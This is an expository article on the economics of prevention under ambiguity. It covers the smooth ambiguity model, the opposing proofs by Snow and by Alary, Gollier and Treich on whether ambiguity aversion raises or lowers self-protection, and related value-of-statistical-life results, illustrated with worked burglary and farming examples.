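# Whether ambiguity aversion increases or decreases spending on self-protection and prevention

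## Prevention, ambiguity and the rule that links them

In economics, self-protection is spending that makes a loss less likely, such as a burglar alarm, a vaccination, or an extra safety check at a nuclear plant. People who pay for it seldom have a reliable estimate of how likely the loss is. Economists call unknown probabilities ambiguity, and use risk for cases where people know the odds but not the outcome. An ambiguity-averse person prefers known odds to unknown odds with the same average. Since about 2010, economists have studied whether ambiguity aversion raises or lowers spending on self-protection. This theoretical literature is small and contains proofs of both answers.

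A homeowner considering a burglar alarm may not know her own risk of burglary or how many burglars an alarm deters. Using FBI data, Peter (2024), in *The economics of self-protection*, roughly estimates the average risk in the United States at 0.986% a year, based on about 1.4 million home burglaries across 142 million housing units in 2017. Over fifteen years, roughly the life of an alarm, that comes to 13.81% if the years are independent. But the average covers both safe and dangerous areas, and the homeowner may not know which kind she lives in.

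The more this ignorance bothers her, the more willing she may be to buy the alarm. But it could also make her less willing, because the alarm costs money for certain and leaves her poorer if a burglar gets in anyway. If she fears the worst about her street, she will give that outcome more weight, and the price of the alarm will hurt more. Economists have formalized both arguments, and which effect is larger depends on details that the everyday version of the question leaves out.

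### Self-protection and self-insurance

Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker introduced the terms self-protection, which lowers the probability of a loss, and self-insurance, which lowers its size, in a 1972 article. A burglar alarm is self-protection, while a safe bolted to the floor is self-insurance because it limits what a burglar can take. Gollier, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *Risk and Choice*, a short history of risk theory, point out that many everyday precautions do both. Driving more slowly makes a crash less likely and less severe. From here on, "prevention" means self-protection alone unless otherwise stated.

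The distinction matters because the two kinds of spending affect a person's finances differently. Self-insurance, like an ordinary insurance policy, leaves the buyer slightly worse off if nothing happens and better off if a loss occurs. Self-protection lowers income equally in every outcome and does not change the size of the loss, as Ehrlich and Becker observed in a passage that Peter quotes. A homeowner who buys an alarm and is burgled anyway is therefore worse off than if she had never bought it, and most of the surprises in this subject stem from that fact.

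### Unknown odds, and two rules for choosing under them

The standard evidence that people dislike unknown odds is a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of red and black. A participant bets on a colour and wins a prize if she draws it. People typically do not care which colour they bet on, but for either colour they strictly prefer to draw from the first urn.

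No single probability can explain these choices. Someone who would rather bet on red from the first urn must think that red has less than an even chance in the second. By the same reasoning, she must think the same of black, yet the two chances must add up to one. Her choices make sense only if she cares about the spread of possible probabilities as well as their average. *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection* (Alary, Gollier and Treich, 2012) states this in a form that also applies to prevention. An ambiguity-averse person prefers a gain with probability 1/2 to the same gain with a probability equally likely to be 1/4 or 3/4.

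Let θ index the scenarios, which are the probability laws that the decision maker regards as possible. For the homeowner, one scenario might be a street with a few opportunist thieves, and another a street where a gang has begun to operate. Probabilities are definite within each scenario, so any act f has an expected utility U(f,θ), which is the sum of the utilities u of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability in that scenario. The decision rules differ in how they combine these expected utilities across scenarios.

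An ambiguity-neutral agent averages U(f,θ) across scenarios, weighting each by how plausible she finds it. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so she gets the same result by using the average probability and ignoring the spread. She is the benchmark throughout, so "more" and "less" prevention mean more or less than she would choose.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed the rule that most work on prevention uses:

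V(f) = E[ φ( U(f,θ) ) ]

Here E is the average over scenarios, and φ is an increasing function applied to each scenario's expected utility before averaging. If φ is a straight line, the agent is ambiguity-neutral. If φ is concave (each further unit of expected utility adds less than the one before), a bad scenario lowers her welfare more than an equally distant good scenario raises it, and she is ambiguity-averse. Just as a concave u represents dislike of uncertain wealth, a concave φ represents dislike of uncertain expected utility.

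The older rule, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler put forward in 1989, goes by the name of maxmin expected utility. This report calls it the worst-case rule:

V(f) = min over θ of U(f,θ)

The agent evaluates each act by its expected utility in the scenario least favourable to that act, then picks the act with the highest value. Once she includes a scenario among those she considers, how plausible she finds it does not affect her choice.

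For a given set of scenarios, Klibanoff and colleagues treat the worst-case rule as the limit of their own model as ambiguity aversion becomes infinite. Suppose a bet yields utility 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses, and that the chance of winning is 1/4 or 3/4 with equal plausibility. An ambiguity-neutral agent values it like a bet with a known 50% chance. An agent with φ(x) = −e^(−αx)/α, which has constant ambiguity aversion α, values it like a bet with a known chance of 46.9% at α = 1, 31.9% at α = 10 and 25.7% at α = 100. The worst-case agent values it like a bet with a known 25% chance.

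The smooth model has a practical advantage for studying the effect of ambiguity aversion. In a draft under the same title, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002) explain that the scenarios and their weights represent the agent's information, while φ represents her attitude. An economist can therefore hold the agent's ignorance fixed and vary only how much she minds it. Under the worst-case rule, a longer list of scenarios might mean that she knows less or that she is more cautious about what she knows, and an economist cannot tell which from her choices alone. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji also concede that it is open to debate whether a reasonable person ought to be ambiguity-averse at all. The prevention results do not depend on the answer, since they describe what an ambiguity-averse person would do.

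### Why risk aversion does not settle the matter

Write w for initial wealth, L for the loss, e for effort (the amount spent on prevention) and p(e,θ) for the probability of loss in scenario θ at effort e, which falls as e rises. Expected utility in scenario θ is

U(e,θ) = p(e,θ)·u(w − e − L) + [1 − p(e,θ)]·u(w − e)

Without ambiguity, there is a single scenario and p depends on effort alone. Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984) showed in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* that, in this case, a more risk-averse person spends more on self-insurance but not necessarily more on self-protection. Their note appeared in a journal the following year and started a line of research that continues today.

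The reason is visible in the condition for the best level of effort:

−p′(e)·[u(w − e) − u(w − e − L)] = p(e)·u′(w − e − L) + [1 − p(e)]·u′(w − e)

The left side is the benefit of one more unit of effort, which is the fall in the loss probability times the difference in utility between avoiding the loss and suffering it. The right side is the cost, which is the utility of the money spent, averaged over the two outcomes. Utility has no natural zero or unit, so we can rescale a second, more risk-averse person's utility to match the first person's at the two final wealth levels. The left side is then the same for both people.

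On the right, the second person's utility is more sharply curved, so it is steeper than the first person's at the low wealth level and flatter at the high one. A dollar spent on the alarm hurts her more if the burglar comes and less if he does not. Whether it hurts her more overall depends on how likely he is to come. If losses are rare, she spends more than the first person, and if they are common she spends less. Gollier and colleagues recall Dionne and Eeckhoudt's example with quadratic utility, where the dividing line is a loss probability of one half. Someone with quadratic utility cares only about the mean and variance of her wealth. The variance is p(1 − p)L², which shrinks as p falls further below one half and grows as p falls towards one half from above.

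Variance is only part of the explanation. Peter isolates the rest with an example in which someone has wealth of 200 and faces a 65% chance of losing 100. She can cut that chance to 35% by paying 30 up front.

| | Bad outcome | Good outcome | Mean | Variance | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without prevention | 100 (65%) | 200 (35%) | 135 | 2,275 | +0.63 |
| With prevention | 70 (35%) | 170 (65%) | 135 | 2,275 | −0.63 |

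The 30 she spends equals the fall in her expected loss, so the mean of her wealth stays the same. The variance also stays the same, because 65% and 35% add up to 100%, but the distribution changes shape. Without prevention she will probably have 100 and may have 200. With it she will probably have 170, but her worst outcome drops from 100 to 70. Prevention has therefore raised downside risk, the economists' term for risk concentrated at low levels of wealth.

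Whether a person accepts such a trade depends on the third derivative of u, not on risk aversion, which is a negative second derivative. People with u‴ > 0 decline, and those with u‴ < 0 accept. The condition u‴ > 0 is called prudence because it also makes people save more when their future income becomes riskier. Logarithmic utility satisfies it. A person with logarithmic utility would find her position as good as a sure wealth of about 127.5 without prevention and 124.6 with it, so she would not spend the 30 on prevention.

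Gollier and colleagues use a pair of lotteries that James Mao devised in 1970 to explain the counterintuitive result that prudent people may refuse protection. Both lotteries start with an even chance of 2 or 1 and attach a coin flip for plus or minus 1 to one of those outcomes. If the flip is attached to the 2, the result is 3 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise. If it is attached to the 1, the result is 2 three quarters of the time and 0 otherwise. Going from the first lottery to the second is like paying for prevention, because the good outcome becomes more likely and both outcomes fall by one. But it also moves the coin flip from the better state to the worse one, where the risk is harder to bear. Mao presented the lotteries to professional risk managers, most of whom disliked the downside risk. Gollier and colleagues also compare buying prevention to buying a raffle ticket, since both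 are a sure payment for a better chance of the good outcome.

Peter chose numbers that cancel everything except downside risk, but the typical household precaution has other effects too. At a 1% annual chance of burglary, an alarm also reduces variance, which makes a risk-averse buyer more inclined to buy it, while prudence makes the buyer less inclined. Whether a probability counts as low also depends on the period, since a risk of 0.986% over one year is 13.81% over fifteen. George Sweeney and Randolph Beard proved in 1992 that no general ranking is possible, because for any two expected-utility maximisers, there is some prevention technology on which the first spends more and another on which the second does. Peter (2025), in *The Self-Protection Problem*, still describes clean results in this area as "notoriously difficult" to derive.

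### The marginal value of effort in good and bad scenarios

So the effect of ambiguity aversion on prevention cannot be inferred from the effect of risk aversion. Ambiguity aversion also works differently from extra risk aversion. Alary and colleagues show that an ambiguity-averse agent behaves like an expected-utility maximiser with more pessimistic probabilities, and changing the probabilities affects choices differently from changing the curvature of u. From this they derive a rule that covers every result in the dispute under the smooth model, including those that conflict.

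The ambiguity-averse agent chooses e to maximise V(e) = E[φ(U(e,θ))]. Let Uₑ(e,θ) stand for the marginal value of effort in scenario θ, that is, the change in expected utility there from spending a little more. Then

V′(e) = E[ φ′(U(e,θ))·Uₑ(e,θ) ]

Let e* be the effort of the ambiguity-neutral benchmark. She stops where the average marginal value is zero, E[Uₑ(e*,θ)] = 0. That does not make it zero in each scenario. At e* she is typically spending too little for some scenarios and too much for others, and the errors balance. Now evaluate the ambiguity-averse agent's slope at that same point. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, and one of the averages is zero, so

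V′(e*) = Cov( φ′(U(e*,θ)), Uₑ(e*,θ) )

Because φ is concave, φ′ is larger where expected utility is lower, so the worse scenarios get more weight. If the marginal value of effort is also higher in those scenarios, the covariance is positive, V is still rising at e*, and ambiguity aversion raises spending on prevention above the benchmark. If the marginal value of effort is lower there, the covariance is negative and ambiguity aversion reduces spending below the benchmark.

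With two scenarios, one of these cases always applies, barring ties. With more, the marginal values may not consistently rise or fall as the scenarios get worse. The sign of the covariance then determines whether ambiguity aversion raises or lowers spending on prevention, and that sign can depend on the exact shape of φ.

The proof in the July 2012 working paper contains a slip. Having shown that V′(e*) is positive, Alary and colleagues write that optimal effort is "less than" e*, but it follows from their argument that it is greater. The lemma as they state it is correct. It assumes that U is concave in e, so that a positive slope at e* means the optimum is higher. This assumption matters because expected utility in a prevention problem can fail to be concave even with one scenario and a risk-averse agent. Peter reports a sufficient condition by Marie-Cécile Fagart and Claude Fluet, that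 the logarithm of the loss probability is convex in effort and absolute risk aversion does not increase with wealth.

An invented example illustrates the rule. The homeowner has wealth of 200 and stands to lose 100. Her utility equals her wealth, which rules out risk aversion. She finds two scenarios equally plausible. Either the thieves are opportunists and the chance of a burglary is 10%, or they are a gang and the chance is 30%. One alarm costs 10 and halves the chance in either scenario. Another costs 5 and stops every opportunist but does nothing against the gang, which knows how to disable it. The last column gives the sure utility she would accept in place of each option if she is ambiguity-averse, with the exponential φ from above and α = 0.05.

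| | Opportunists | Gang | Average | Sure equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 190 | 170 | 180 | 177.6 |
| Alarm that halves the chance | 185 | 175 | 180 | 179.4 |
| Alarm that stops only opportunists | 195 | 165 | 180 | 174.8 |

The ambiguity-neutral homeowner is indifferent among all three rows. The ambiguity-averse homeowner buys the first alarm because it does the most good on the dangerous street and so narrows the gap between the scenarios. Her attitude to ambiguity is the same when she refuses the second alarm, which she does because it widens that gap.

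The same weights give the distorted probability, the loss probability that an ambiguity-averse agent acts on:

p̂ = E[ p(e,θ)·φ′(U(e,θ)) ] / E[ φ′(U(e,θ)) ]

The probability p̂ is an average of the scenario probabilities in which each scenario counts in proportion to φ′. In the example without an alarm, the gang scenario gets a weight of 73% instead of the 50% it would get under ambiguity neutrality, which makes p̂ 24.6% instead of the plain average of 20%. She still considers the two scenarios equally plausible. The distortion also depends on the stakes, because φ′ depends on expected utility. For good outcomes, the distortion reverses, so an ambiguity-averse person acts as though a windfall were less likely than its average probability.

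With these weights the ambiguity-averse agent's condition for the best effort looks much like the one for known probabilities:

−p̂ₑ·[u(w − e) − u(w − e − L)] = p̂·u′(w − e − L) + (1 − p̂)·u′(w − e)

The new term p̂ₑ averages, with the same φ′ weights, how fast effort lowers the loss probability in each scenario. Ambiguity aversion now affects both sides of the equation. On the right, p̂ exceeds the average probability, so the agent acts as though the loss were more likely. That raises the cost of effort whenever u is concave, because a risk-averse person can least spare the money after a loss. On the left, the benefit of effort rises if effort lowers the loss probability fastest in the dangerous scenarios, and falls if it does so in the safe ones.

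Ambiguity aversion raises spending on self-insurance, because an ambiguity-averse agent gives more weight to scenarios where a loss is likely, and a safe is worth more at the margin on a street with more burglars. For self-protection, the effect depends on how the loss probability p(e,θ) responds to effort e in each scenario θ. If effort lowers the probability by the same number of percentage points in every scenario, ambiguity aversion leaves the marginal benefit of effort unchanged but raises its marginal cost, so a risk-averse agent spends less. Alary and colleagues prove this as their core case. If effort lowers the probability by the same proportion in every scenario, the marginal benefit rises by more than the marginal cost and she spends more, as Arthur Snow proved in 2011.

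## The case that ambiguity aversion raises prevention

### Removing a risk altogether

Some precautions remove a risk completely. A family that fills in its swimming pool no longer has to wonder how likely a child is to drown in it. Removing the risk also removes any doubt about its size, and an ambiguity-averse person will pay extra for that. Alary and colleagues prove this in a few lines. Suppose the homeowner could pay an amount P and be certain of never being burgled. The most she would pay satisfies

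u(w − P) = φ⁻¹( E[ φ(U(θ)) ] )

where U(θ) is her expected utility in scenario θ if she does not pay, and φ⁻¹ turns the average back into units of expected utility. When φ is concave, the right side is at most E[U(θ)] (Jensen's inequality), which is what an ambiguity-neutral person would put there. The ambiguity-averse person therefore values her unprotected position less and pays at least as much to leave it. The proof makes no use of risk aversion.

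Suppose that she has logarithmic utility and wealth of 200 and stands to lose 100. If she knows that the chance of a burglary is 10%, her position is as good as a sure wealth of 186.6, so she would pay up to 13.4 to remove the risk. Of this, 10 is the expected loss and 3.4 is the extra she pays because she dislikes risk. (Alary and colleagues count only the extra, since their agent pays to replace her uncertain wealth with its average.)

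Now suppose that she does not know the chance of a burglary. Either her street has no burglars or the chance is 20%, and she finds the two equally plausible, so the average probability is still 10%. An ambiguity-neutral homeowner still pays 13.4. With the exponential φ and α = 10, an ambiguity-averse one pays 17.5. As α rises, the payment approaches 25.9, which is nearly double the ambiguity-neutral payment and equals what she would pay to remove a known risk of 20%.

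Berger (2015), in *The impact of ambiguity and prudence on prevention decisions*, shows that the result also holds when the buyer pays in one period and faces the risk in the next. But the proof applies only if the payment works in every scenario. If she doubts that it will, she is exchanging one unknown probability for another. The proof also covers only an all-or-nothing purchase, whereas a homeowner can rarely make burglary impossible and usually has to decide how much to spend on making it less likely.

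### Cutting the risk by the same proportion in every scenario

Full elimination cuts the loss probability by 100% in every scenario. Snow (2011), in *Ambiguity aversion and the propensities for self-insurance and self-protection*, proved that ambiguity aversion also raises spending on partial cuts if the percentage is the same in every scenario. A vaccine whose efficacy is well measured, taken against a disease of unknown prevalence, roughly fits this description. The loss probability is then

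p(e,θ) = θ·p(e)

where θ is the unknown baseline risk and p(e) is the fraction of it that remains after effort e. Write Δ(e) = u(w − e) − u(w − e − L) for the difference in utility between avoiding the loss and suffering it. Expected utility in scenario θ is u(w − e) − θ·p(e)·Δ(e), and its slope in e gives the marginal value of effort:

Uₑ(e,θ) = θ·A(e) − u′(w − e)

A(e) = −p′(e)·Δ(e) − p(e)·[u′(w − e − L) − u′(w − e)]

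The first part of A is the benefit of a lower loss probability, and the second is the additional pain of having spent the money if the loss happens anyway. For a risk-averse person these have opposite signs, so A could in principle be negative, and effort would then be worth less in dangerous scenarios than in safe ones.

The ambiguity-neutral agent's own choice rules this out. She stops at e*, where the average marginal value is zero, so E(θ)·A(e*) = u′(w − e*). The right side is positive because more money is always better, and therefore A(e*) is positive. Substituting for A(e*) gives

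Uₑ(e*,θ) = u′(w − e*)·[θ/E(θ) − 1]

At the benchmark level of effort, another dollar of prevention is thus worth spending in exactly those scenarios where the baseline risk is above average. Expected utility falls as θ rises, so the marginal value of effort is highest where the agent is worst off. By the covariance rule, ambiguity aversion raises effort.

For a risk-averse agent, the utility cost of effort also rises with θ, but more slowly than the benefit. Doubling θ doubles the benefit of an alarm but not the utility cost of paying for it, because the agent bears most of that cost whether or not a burglar comes.

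Hong and Seog, in *Ambiguity Aversion and Insurance Demand When Indemnity is Uncertain*, report Snow's explanation that a little more effort at e* moves the expected utilities closer together without changing their average. They also credit him with the stronger result that effort keeps rising as ambiguity aversion increases.

The same reasoning works for large changes in effort, even where expected utility is not concave in e. Any effort e below e* costs less, so u(w − e) is higher than u(w − e*). The ambiguity-neutral agent still prefers e*, so p(e)·Δ(e) must be larger at e than at e*. Because θ multiplies p(e)·Δ(e), expected utility varies more across scenarios at e. An ambiguity-averse agent therefore also prefers e* to e, since e gives an average expected utility that is no higher and a spread that is wider.

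To see the size of the effect, suppose the homeowner with logarithmic utility has a baseline risk of either 10% or 30%, with equal plausibility. Let p(e) = exp(−e/10), so every 7 she spends roughly halves the remaining risk. She spends 9.6 if she is ambiguity-neutral and 10.8 if α = 10. As α grows, her spending approaches 13.7, which is what she would spend if she knew the baseline was 30%.

Alary and colleagues, best known for the opposite result, accept Snow's result and sketch a proof of it in a footnote. The dispute is over how often his assumption holds. He assumes the homeowner knows exactly what percentage of burglaries an alarm prevents, but doesn't know how many there would be without it. This is reasonable for a vaccine with good trial data, but less so for a new security system facing unfamiliar thieves. If the percentage is lower in the more dangerous scenarios, the benefit of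 effort no longer rises in proportion to θ. If it is low enough there, ambiguity aversion reduces prevention, as it did for the alarm that stopped only opportunists.

### Reducing the size of the loss

For self-insurance, the argument does not depend on a proportional technology. Let θ now be the loss probability itself, which spending cannot change, and let L(e) be the loss that remains after spending e on, say, a safe. Then

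U(e,θ) = θ·u(w − e − L(e)) + (1 − θ)·u(w − e)

Uₑ(e,θ) = θ·[−L′(e) − 1]·u′(w − e − L(e)) − (1 − θ)·u′(w − e)

People buy a safe only if the last dollar spent on it saves more than a dollar in a burglary, so the term in square brackets is positive. A higher θ makes the first term larger and the second smaller, so the safe's marginal value is higher on a dangerous street. Ambiguity aversion therefore always raises spending on the safe when there are only two outcomes, as Snow also proved.

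For the risk-neutral homeowner of the earlier table, a safe that costs 10 and halves the loss gives the same expected utilities as the alarm that halves the chance of burglary, so she values the two equally under ambiguity. If she is risk-averse, the two differ, because a burglary leaves her with 90 if she bought the alarm and 140 if she bought the safe. More weight on the dangerous scenario makes her regret the price of the alarm more, but it makes her value the safe more, since the safe saves her money in the outcome where she needs it most.

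With more than two outcomes, the result needs a condition. Alary and colleagues assume that the probability of one outcome is ambiguous but the relative odds of the others are known. Ambiguity aversion then raises spending on protection against the ambiguous outcome if that outcome leaves the person with less than the certainty equivalent of the others, meaning the sure amount she would accept in place of them. It lowers spending if the outcome leaves her with more.

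The second case can arise when someone faces a worse risk than the one she can guard against. Imagine a farmer with logarithmic utility who will have 150 if there is a frost. Without frost, she has an even chance of 200 in a good season and 50 in a drought, which is worth a sure 100 to her. She does not know how likely frost is. Frost leaves her worse off than a good season would, but it is better than her overall prospects without frost, so the worst scenario for her is one in which frost is rare and drought is more likely. Covers against frost are least useful in that scenario, so ambiguity aversion makes her spend less on them.

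Market insurance follows the same pattern. Alary and colleagues show that when only one loss is possible, ambiguity aversion always raises the share of it that a person insures. When losses vary in size but only the chance of having one is ambiguous, she still wants a straight deductible policy, which pays everything above a fixed amount, and ambiguity aversion lowers the deductible she chooses.

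This no longer holds when the chance of a large loss is unknown. In a numerical example, someone with wealth of 3 may lose 0, 1 or 2, and does not know whether the chance of losing 2 is zero or one half. The best policy pays 0.41 on the small loss and 1.63 on the large one. She ends up richer after the large loss than after the small one because the policy also insures her against being wrong about the odds.

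If the ambiguity is spread arbitrarily over several outcomes, ambiguity aversion no longer guarantees higher coverage. Alary and colleagues infer this from Gollier (2011), which showed that an ambiguity-averse investor may hold more of an ambiguous asset. Severity can also be ambiguous, as when a driver knows her chance of a crash but not how bad it would be. For this case, Berger adds conditions on φ and the scenarios to his two-period model. One sufficient condition on the scenarios is that they can be ranked from better to worse, with the worse ones shifting probability towards lower wealth.

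This case assumes that protection works when it is needed. Peter and Ying (2017), in *Optimal Insurance Demand when Contract Nonperformance Risk is Perceived as Ambiguous*, study a buyer who does not know how likely her insurer is to default. Her demand for insurance is lower than it would be without ambiguity, and it falls further as her ambiguity aversion rises. Hong and Seog find that the effect can be positive or negative when the uncertainty is about how much the insurer will pay on a valid claim. Extra coverage reduces her exposure to the loss but makes her more dependent on the insurer's payment. A safe of unknown strength has the same drawback, since the benefit of spending more on it depends on how strong it is.

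### When the loss is death

In the burglary case, ambiguity aversion raises the cost of self-protection because money is worth more to someone who has just been robbed. If the loss is the person's own death, the opposite may be true. Treich (2010), in *The value of a statistical life under ambiguity aversion*, examined this case using the value of a statistical life, the measure that governments apply to safety regulation. It is the rate at which people give up money for a small reduction in their chance of dying. For someone who would pay 500 dollars to cut that chance by 1 in 10,000, it is 5 million dollars.

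Let u(w) be the utility of wealth if she lives and v(w) its utility if she dies, which comes from what she leaves to others. Bleichrodt, Courbage and Rey (2019), in *The value of a statistical life under changes in ambiguity*, give the formula for the smooth model. In terms of the distorted probability p̂, it becomes

VSL = [u(w) − v(w)] / [(1 − p̂)·u′(w) + p̂·v′(w)]

The numerator is the benefit of a lower chance of dying. It does not depend on p̂, because in this formula the payment lowers her chance of dying by the same number of percentage points in every scenario. The denominator is the expected value to her of the dollar she gives up. She would rather live than die, so ambiguity aversion raises p̂ above the average probability and shifts weight in the denominator from u′ to v′. If an extra dollar is worth less to her dead than alive, the denominator shrinks and she will pay more.

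In the burglary problem the weight moves the other way, towards the larger marginal utility, so ambiguity aversion makes her less willing to pay for an equal-points reduction in risk from an alarm but more willing to pay for the same reduction from a safer car. Courbage and Rey (2016), in *Value of Statistical Life and Changes in Ambiguity*, derive Treich's result as a condition on one covariance, which requires that the scenarios given extra weight be those in which her money is, on average, worth less to her.

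Treich's explanation is the "dead anyway" effect, which John Pratt and Richard Zeckhauser named in 1996. Someone who is likely to die soon has little reason to save money she may not live to spend, and an ambiguity-averse person behaves as though her baseline risk were higher than its average.

The condition v′ < u′ clearly holds for a person who does not care what happens to her money after her death. It may fail for a parent of young children with no life insurance, because her savings might matter more to her if she died. If so, the sign reverses. According to the working paper *The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002), the usual explanation of the effect also depends on the absence of markets for life insurance and annuities. If both were available at fair prices, a person could move money between survival and death until an extra dollar was worth the same to her in each. The change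 in p̂ would then have no effect on the expected utility she gives up by paying for prevention.

Even where the sign is clear, the effect is usually small. Suppose that v′ is zero, which makes the effect as large as it can be without v′ being negative. If the average chance of dying is 1 in 10,000 and ambiguity aversion makes her act as though it were 1 in 1,000, the value of a statistical life rises by 0.09%. If the average is 1% and she acts as though it were 10%, the value rises by 10%. Treich concluded from a numerical example that ambiguity aversion cannot justify the large premium that environmental policy seems to put on ambiguous risks. An earlier working paper of the same title, *The Value of a Statistical Life under Ambiguity Aversion* (2008), describes the expected effect on prevention as "modest".

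Treich compared an ambiguous risk with a known one, so the direction of the result may not hold for other comparisons. Bleichrodt and colleagues point out that real choices are usually between two ambiguous risks, such as the risks from climate change before and after research has narrowed the range of estimated deaths. In their example, the chance of dying in the first situation is equally plausibly 20 percentage points above or below its average. In the second, it is 20 points above with plausibility 1/2, 10 points below with plausibility 3/8, and 50 points below with plausibility 1/8.

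The second situation has the same average as the first and a wider spread. A mildly ambiguity-averse person has a higher value of a statistical life there than in the first, but a strongly ambiguity-averse person has a lower one. The worst scenario is identical in both, but in the second situation most of the remaining plausibility is closer to it, so that plausibility retains more of its weight and keeps p̂ lower. To rule out such reversals, Bleichrodt and colleagues limit how strong ambiguity prudence (φ‴ > 0, the counterpart of u‴ > 0) can be. They still find that, with the ambiguity held fixed, a more ambiguity-averse person has a higher value of a statistical life.

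The value of a statistical life measures willingness to pay for a small, given reduction in the risk of death. A person who chooses her own level of effort must also consider what that effort achieves in each scenario. Treich found that ambiguity aversion lowers the marginal cost of self-protection against death but may well lower its marginal benefit too, for example if precautions are least effective where the danger is greatest. He called the total effect on self-protection "unclear".

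## The case that ambiguity aversion lowers prevention

### The cost effect

Alary and colleagues argue that ambiguity aversion lowers prevention through the cost effect. The more likely a homeowner thinks a burglary is, the more utility she expects to lose by paying for an alarm.

Some precautions lower the probability of a loss by the same number of percentage points in every scenario. Suppose a homeowner knows that wiring as old as hers starts a fire in two homes out of a hundred, but has no idea how likely a wildfire is. Rewiring the house lowers her chance of a fire by about two percentage points, however likely a wildfire is. The possible probabilities of a fire all fall but stay as far apart as before, so rewiring reduces the risk without changing the ambiguity.

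Their Proposition 3 concerns the most she would pay for a small cut of this kind. With two outcomes, her willingness to pay per unit of probability is

WTP = [u(w) − u(w − L)] / [p̂·u′(w − L) + (1 − p̂)·u′(w)]

This formula has the same form as the value of a statistical life, with a loss of money in place of death. Only its denominator, the expected marginal utility of wealth, depends on the distorted probability p̂. A risk-averse person values an extra dollar more after a loss, so a higher p̂ raises the denominator and she pays less.

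Suppose a person has logarithmic utility, wealth of 200 and a possible loss of 100. If she knows the chance of loss is 10%, she is willing to pay about 126 per unit of probability, or 1.26 to cut the chance by one percentage point. At a known 20%, she is willing to pay about 115.5 per unit. If the chance is instead either 5% or 25%, and she finds 5% three times as plausible, the average is 10%. An ambiguity-neutral person would still pay 126 per unit. If she is ambiguity-averse, with the exponential φ and α = 16, she acts as though the chance were about 20% and would pay only 115.5.

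The same woman would pay more than an ambiguity-neutral woman to remove the risk completely, because complete removal, unlike a one-point cut, rules out paying and still suffering the loss.

For rare losses, the cost effect is small. If the average chance is 1% and she acts as if it were 2%, her willingness to pay falls by only 1%, because she still expects to bear almost all of the cost in the state where she has not been robbed.

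Proposition 4 extends the result to the effort she chooses. With Δ(e) again standing for the utility difference between avoiding and suffering the loss, the marginal value of effort in scenario θ at the benchmark e* is

Uₑ(e*,θ) = −pₑ(e*,θ)·Δ(e*) − { p(e*,θ)·u′(w − e* − L) + [1 − p(e*,θ)]·u′(w − e*) }

Here pₑ is the change in the loss probability from a little more effort. If that change is the same in every scenario, the first term is too. The term in curly brackets is the utility she loses by spending the money, and it is higher where the loss is more likely. Effort is therefore worth least in the scenarios where she is worst off, so by the covariance rule she spends less than the benchmark.

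The spread of her expected utilities leads to the same conclusion. Expected utility differs between two scenarios by the gap in their loss probabilities times Δ(e). Effort doesn't change that gap, but it makes her poorer, and a loss of 100 hurts a poorer person more. Δ(e) therefore grows with effort, and so does the spread of her expected utilities.

This argument depends on risk aversion. For a risk-neutral person, Δ(e) equals L at every level of effort and a dollar is worth the same in every outcome. The best effort is then the same in every scenario, so ambiguity aversion does not change it.

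### When the loss is not the worst outcome

With more than two outcomes, the decision maker may not value an extra dollar most after the loss she is trying to prevent. Alary and colleagues consider ambiguity about only one outcome, as in their self-insurance result, and compare her wealth in that outcome with two summaries of her wealth in the others. One is the certainty equivalent, as before. The other is the precautionary equivalent, the sure amount at which marginal utility equals its average across the other outcomes.

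The certainty equivalent determines whether ambiguity aversion raises or lowers p̂, and the precautionary equivalent determines whether a higher p̂ makes money more or less valuable to the decision-maker. Alary and colleagues assume decreasing absolute risk aversion, meaning that a person will pay less to avoid a given gamble as she gets richer. This assumption, which logarithmic utility satisfies, implies that the precautionary equivalent is lower than the certainty equivalent.

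Without a frost, the farmer has an even chance of 200 or 50, which has a certainty equivalent of 100 and a precautionary equivalent of 80. If a frost would leave her with 60, ambiguity aversion lowers what she will pay for a small cut in its probability, as it did for the homeowner. If a frost would leave her with 90, ambiguity aversion raises what she will pay. A frost is still worse for her on the whole, so she acts as though it were more likely. But a frost also rules out the drought, when she would need the money most, so paying for prevention hurts her less on average if frost is more likely.

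The range between the two equivalents is narrow in this example, and it disappears when there are only two outcomes. For a burglary or a house fire, the ambiguous outcome is usually also the one in which wealth is lowest, so the standard form of the cost effect applies.

### Effort that works worst where the danger is greatest

Proposition 5 drops the assumption that effort doesn't affect ambiguity. If effort removes fewer percentage points from the probability of loss in the more dangerous scenarios, the possible probabilities spread out as the decision maker spends more. For example, a flood wall may hold back ordinary floods but not the extreme ones that a changing climate might bring. In the bad scenarios, the marginal benefit of effort is then lower and its marginal cost is higher, so ambiguity aversion reduces effort for both reasons.

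An invented example shows how much each reason matters. The homeowner has the same utility, wealth and possible loss as before. Her chance of a burglary is 10% if her street is safe and 30% if it is dangerous, and she considers the two equally likely. She chooses how much to spend on an alarm. Spending e lowers the chance of a burglary, averaged over the two cases, by 6·[1 − exp(−e/3)] percentage points, up to a maximum of 6. The three alarms in the table differ only in how they divide this reduction between the two cases.

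| Most points the alarm can remove | Ambiguity-neutral | α = 10 | Limit as α grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 if safe, 9 if dangerous (same proportion) | 2.61 | 3.20 | 3.64 |
| 6 if safe, 6 if dangerous (same points) | 2.61 | 2.45 | 2.35 |
| 9 if safe, 3 if dangerous (widens the ambiguity) | 2.61 | 1.22 | 0.20 |

An ambiguity-neutral homeowner spends the same on all three because they have the same average effect. In the middle row, only the cost effect applies, and it lowers spending by 6% at α = 10 and by 10% in the limit. In the bottom row, spending falls by more than half at α = 10 and almost disappears in the limit, because the alarm is hardly worth buying on a dangerous street.

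The top row is Snow's case of equal proportional cuts, in which ambiguity aversion raises spending. Alary and colleagues see no conflict with their own propositions, which cover alarms that remove no more percentage points of risk on the dangerous street than on the safer one. An equal proportional cut removes more on the dangerous street. They add that when effort removes more points in the dangerous scenarios, the effect has no general sign without a further assumption such as Snow's, because the benefit and the cost of effort are then both higher where the loss is more likely.

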